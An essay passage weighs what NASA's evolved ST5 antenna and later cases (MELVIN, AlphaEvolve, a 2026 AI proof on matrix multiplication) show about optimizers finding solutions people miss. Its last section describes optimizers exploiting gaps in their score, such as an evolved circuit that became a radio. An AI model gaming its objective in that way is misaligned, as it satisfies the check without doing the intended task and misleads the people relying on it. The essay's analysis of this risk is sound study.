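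## What one antenna can show about optimizers in general

The ST5 antenna plays a small part in the debate about how soon AI might transform the world. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, Kokotajlo (2021) asked what people could build with the ideas of 2020 and a trillion times more computing power (an OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten). He sketched five projects and estimated a 90 percent chance that such a world would soon produce AI with effects at least as large as those of the industrial revolution.

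One of the five, which Kokotajlo called Skunkworks, starts from a picture of the evolved antennas. He wrote that they were "massively more efficient and high-performing" than the contractor's antennas and took less human effort. In a footnote, he quoted the ST5 team's efficiency figures of 38, 80 and 93 percent and its labour estimates. The footnote supports only this comparison, and the team never defined "efficiency". He also wrote that the evolved antennas replaced the contractor's, but each satellite carried one of each.

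Kokotajlo's larger point was that this kind of search would become much more powerful with more computing. He imagined rocket engineers with a trillion times more computing power. They could use a million times more computation on each simulation and run a million simulations, testing 1,000 variations of a design in each of 1,000 generations. He was "not sure" this would be a big deal, but suggested that it might help people design nanomachines or help small states build weapons of mass destruction.

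One reviewer of Kokotajlo's post objected that the examples "describe inputs, not outcomes". Skunkworks specifies how much computing the engineers use, but readers have to assume that the result is remarkable. Kokotajlo agreed that he could have argued more for the outcomes. He said he had lacked space and time, and had been wary of publishing a forceful case for particular designs of powerful AI. The antenna matters more to Skunkworks than its brief mention suggests, because it comes from the only evolutionary search there whose results he describes.

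The antenna also turns up in popular writing. Derho (2024), in *AI*, cites it as a sign that AI "has redefined engineering design".

### From the antenna to a general claim

Neither writer sets out all the steps between one antenna and a conclusion about optimizers in general. A full argument would need something like these four premises:

1. A simple search with no understanding of antennas found a good design.
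2. Human experts would not have found it.
3. The search succeeded because of a general feature of search, its freedom from human habits.
4. More powerful optimizers will therefore find more such solutions, in more fields, and people will be poor at predicting them.

### What people supplied

The first premise is accurate about the algorithm, which contained no theory of antennas. But people chose the antenna's general form and how designs were encoded and scored, and they had a simulator fast and accurate enough to test thousands of candidates.

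Robert Marks, William Dembski and Winston Ewert make a general version of this objection. They argue that evolutionary algorithms succeed because their designers supply information about where to look. Dembski and Marks call it active information and measure it in bits:

active information = log₂(q / p)

Here p is the chance that random guessing succeeds, and q is the chance that the designed search succeeds in the same number of trials.

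In the 1990s, Linden used a genetic algorithm to design a seven-wire antenna, and it needed about 9,000 simulations for each success. Linden estimated that one random design in 600 trillion would pass, so 9,000 random designs would have about one chance in 67 billion of including a good one. If we treat the genetic algorithm's success as nearly certain, the active information is roughly 36 bits, which is equivalent to correctly halving the list of candidates 36 times.

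Linden supplied a general assumption, that designs similar to good ones are worth trying, and a simulator that modeled the physics. He couldn't tell from either which crooked shape would work, so it doesn't follow that he knew 36 bits' worth of facts about which antennas were good. The first premise holds if "no understanding" refers to the rule for generating designs, but not if it refers to the whole project. The simulator contained a great deal of knowledge about antennas, and the engineers had to understand why the four-armed form could not radiate straight up before they could replace it.

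An optimizer's results depend as much on how it scores designs as on its simulator. Hackaday's *Bruteforcing Accidental Antenna Designs* (2026) describes a novice's automated search for antenna shapes. Readers complained that the search seemed to neglect how much power the shapes radiated, and one suggested that the results might be "glorified 50 ohm loads". A 50-ohm resistor reflects almost nothing back into a 50-ohm cable, but it turns the power into heat instead of radio waves. A search that scored only reflection would rate the resistor as nearly perfect. Both of the first ST5 scores included gain, on which a resistor would have failed.

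### Whether people would have found it

Nobody tested the second premise on other designers, so it rests mainly on the opinions of the people involved. The lack of a comparison with other search methods matters less here than it might seem, because even if simple hill climbing had found an equally good antenna, people could still have missed it. The credit would then go to automated trial and error in general instead of to evolution. Linden's earlier results suggest that it should, since hill climbing also worked for him.

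A program called MELVIN is better evidence that search can beat experts working on the same problem. The physicist Mario Krenn wrote it to look for experiments in quantum optics. It combined standard building blocks at random and calculated what each arrangement would do. Krenn told Scientific American that within a few hours it found a solution that three experimentalists and one theorist had failed to find in months. He then had it add useful arrangements to its set of building blocks so later searches could reuse them.

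MELVIN supports the second premise more directly than the antenna does, because the four scientists wanted the answer and had worked on the same problem. The ST5 contractor was aiming at a different gain pattern and had no reason to look for a crooked wire. Still, four scientists are a small sample, and others might have succeeded. Like the ST5 software, MELVIN relied on parts that people had chosen and on calculations that could quickly confirm a result.

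### Search without human habits

According to the third premise, the search succeeded because of something every search has in common. David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997 that no search method has an advantage on every kind of problem. In their "no free lunch" theorems, a problem is any assignment of scores to a finite set of designs. All methods that never test the same design twice do equally well when averaged over all such assignments.

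A small example shows why. Suppose three designs, A, B and C, are arranged in a row and each is either good or bad, so there are eight possible problems. An engineer can test two designs and wants to find a good one.

| Problems included | Successes testing A, then B | Successes testing A, then C |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Only the six in which B matches at least one neighbour | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

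Across all eight problems, testing A gives no information about B or C, so the order of testing makes no difference. If neighbours tend to have similar results, however, a bad result at A makes C a better second test than A's neighbour B. A method that suits this structure has an advantage.

Wire antennas have structure too. Moving the end of a wire slightly usually changes the gain slightly, so a good antenna tends to have other fairly good ones near it. Otherwise, hill climbing could not have worked for Linden. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, segyges points out that the problems people want to solve are generally not random, and that a technique that works on one often works on others. The essay criticizes van Rooij and coauthors, who argued in 2024 that learning human-like intelligence from data is intractable, partly on the grounds that a fifteen-minute conversation has about 10²⁷⁰ possible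 situations. The number of possibilities alone is little evidence of how hard a problem is. Linden's search space contained about 4 × 10³¹ strings, and his algorithm needed only thousands of simulations to find an acceptable one.

The theorems allow search to succeed on antennas, but they undermine the idea that ignorance is an advantage in itself. A designer's habits are partly knowledge of the problem's structure, so they save time when they are right, though a designer with wrong habits will miss good designs.

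The board game Go is an unusually clear case of an optimizer both rediscovering human solutions and finding new ones. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes David Silver of Google DeepMind on AlphaGo Zero, a program that started without human habits and learned by playing against itself. Over 40 days of training, it discovered the corner patterns that human players had refined over thousands of years. It then dropped some of them, but only where it found better patterns of its own, which top players now study.

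The third premise is more plausible in a narrower form. Search can find what people miss when the problem has structure it can follow and convention keeps people from trying good designs. ST5 clearly met the first condition. Linden's view that engineers favour simple, symmetrical shapes suggests that it also met the second, but the contractor's engineers followed convention and still produced a comparable antenna.

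### More powerful search, in more fields

A single published success can't show how often similar searches fail, and the ST5 team reported no failure rate. Collections of surprising results have the same weakness. Dharna and colleagues present 26 stories from the work of more than 100 researchers, chosen because something unexpected happened. The stories show that such events occur in many branches of AI, but they can't show how many projects ended with an ordinary result or no result.

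Later antenna work gives some support to the fourth premise. Hornby's 2006 paper on the Age-Layered Population Structure (ALPS) addressed a common failure in which a population settles on mediocre designs and stops improving. His algorithm kept adding new random designs and at first let them compete only with others whose ancestry was similarly short. It produced better antennas than ordinary evolutionary algorithms did, and more reliably. A stronger search therefore found designs that weaker ones missed, which also means that ordinary evolutionary search can miss good designs too. NASA later flew evolved antennas on LADEE, a lunar orbiter launched in 2013, so ST5 was not an isolated success. But both missions needed small antennas that engineers could simulate well.

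Extending the method to other fields depends heavily on whether engineers can score candidates with little computation. Kokotajlo's Skunkworks would test a million candidates per design, but SpaceNews had already reported that the ST5 software examined "millions". The rocket engineers in Skunkworks would gain mainly from more detailed simulations, since simulating burning fuel in an engine takes far more detail than simulating a bent wire.

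Engineers designing radio chips have found one way to speed up the search. MathWorks, which sells software they used, describes a project in which they searched among flat metal structures of arbitrary shape. The engineers ran conventional simulations and used the results to train a neural network that predicts a structure's behaviour from its image. Because the network was faster than simulation, they could start from the behaviour they wanted and work back to a shape. They had the chips manufactured, which provided a check on the network's predictions. MathWorks does not report that any expert had expected the approach to fail, so the project is evidence that optimizers are used more widely, but it is little evidence about human foresight.

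NASA now applies related methods to the structural parts of spacecraft. In *Emerging Technologies for Astrophysics Missions* (2026), a workshop report, a slide by Ryan McClelland of the Goddard Space Flight Center lists ten times faster development and three times better performance for what he calls "evolved structures". The slide is a short advertisement for the work and does not include a baseline for either figure.

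AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, gives a rare indication of how often a powerful search beats people. It is an evolutionary algorithm in which a language model proposes changes to computer programs and automatic tests score the results. Google DeepMind tried it on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known solution in about 75 percent of them and found a better one in about 20 percent. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best, 49, came from a method Volker Strassen published in 1969. Because the record stood for 56 years, it seems that people had missed something, though this doesn't show that anyone had predicted the record couldn't be beaten.

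Even on problems its developers had selected, AlphaEvolve usually found no better solution than people already had. It also fits the third premise badly, because its language model was trained on code and text written by people, so it started with many human habits and still found new solutions.

### The exponent of matrix multiplication

A result from November 2026 is a harder test of human foresight, because many experts already had a definite expectation. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices in the obvious way takes about n³ multiplications, while Strassen's 1969 method takes about n^2.81. Mathematicians write ω for the lowest exponent that any method can approach, and by 2024 they had shown that it was at most about 2.371. It cannot be less than 2, since the answer has n² entries.

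*Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) says that many researchers expected the exponent of matrix multiplication to be 2. Their reasons were partly aesthetic. *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (Quanta Magazine, 2021) attributed opinions on the matter to "a sense of how the world should be". OpenAI has since released an AI-generated proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4.

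The proof has two halves. The first, which OpenAI released in October, established that methods with an exponent of 9/4 exist. Several mathematicians then proved this again, and *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) describes an explicit method. The second half established that no method can do better. Its main argument supposes that a better method exists and uses it to compress certain networks repeatedly, until they become smaller than a separate theorem allows. OpenAI reports a formal version of the result in Lean, a program that checks each step of a proof. It covers methods that add, subtract and multiply.

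The AI was searching for an argument, so nobody could list the candidates in advance or score each one as the ST5 team did. The formal check at the end mattered. Maier reports that in October OpenAI withdrew three other manuscripts, which had not been formally checked, after someone found a sign error.

This case is much stronger evidence than the antenna that people can be wrong about what an optimizer will find. Many experts had expected ω to be 2, but none had predicted that a crooked wire would fail to meet ST5's requirements. Like AlphaEvolve, though, this case is poor evidence for the benefits of starting without human ideas, because the October result drew on a theory Strassen developed.

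It also limits the fourth premise. The November proof rules out any method with an exponent below 9/4, however powerful the search, though someone extrapolating from decades of falling exponents might have expected search to reach 2. How much an optimizer can improve on human work depends on how much room the problem leaves, and people may overestimate or underestimate that room.

People can also overlook what an optimizer has already found. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the November paper contained a second important result, on how large a logic circuit must be to decide whether all the items in a list are different. Nobody at OpenAI noticed it until two outside mathematicians pointed it out.

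### Unpredictable solutions and harmful ones

An optimizer can produce an unexpected solution because it searched well or because people gave it the wrong goal. AI Impacts keeps a list of unexpected solutions that includes both kinds. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), an influential book on the risks of advanced AI, alludes to a case where the two overlap. According to *Animals vs Robots*, published by How We Get To Next, the researchers Bird and Layzell evolved circuits to produce an oscillating signal and expected an oscillator, but got a radio. The circuit used tracks on its own board as an antenna and amplified a faint signal from nearby machines. It produced the signal it was scored on, but would presumably have stopped working away from those machines.

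Unpredictability is a reason for caution, because engineers who cannot foresee which solution a search will find also cannot be sure that it won't exploit a gap in the score. Dharna and colleagues stress that the same optimization process drives both breakthroughs and exploits. Whether an exploit does serious damage depends on what the solution can affect, what the score leaves out, and whether people can test the solution before they rely on it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that an unexpected strategy need not lead to an unacceptable outcome, and that evidence for one step towards a catastrophe does not automatically support the rest. Kokotajlo's worry about weapons is different because it concerns people who get exactly the design they asked for.

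The antenna is evidence only that people may fail to predict a solution. It was a piece of bent wire that could only radiate well or badly, and engineers measured it before it flew. The first design had a serious weakness, a lack of gain straight up, but this did no harm because the engineers replaced that antenna before launch.
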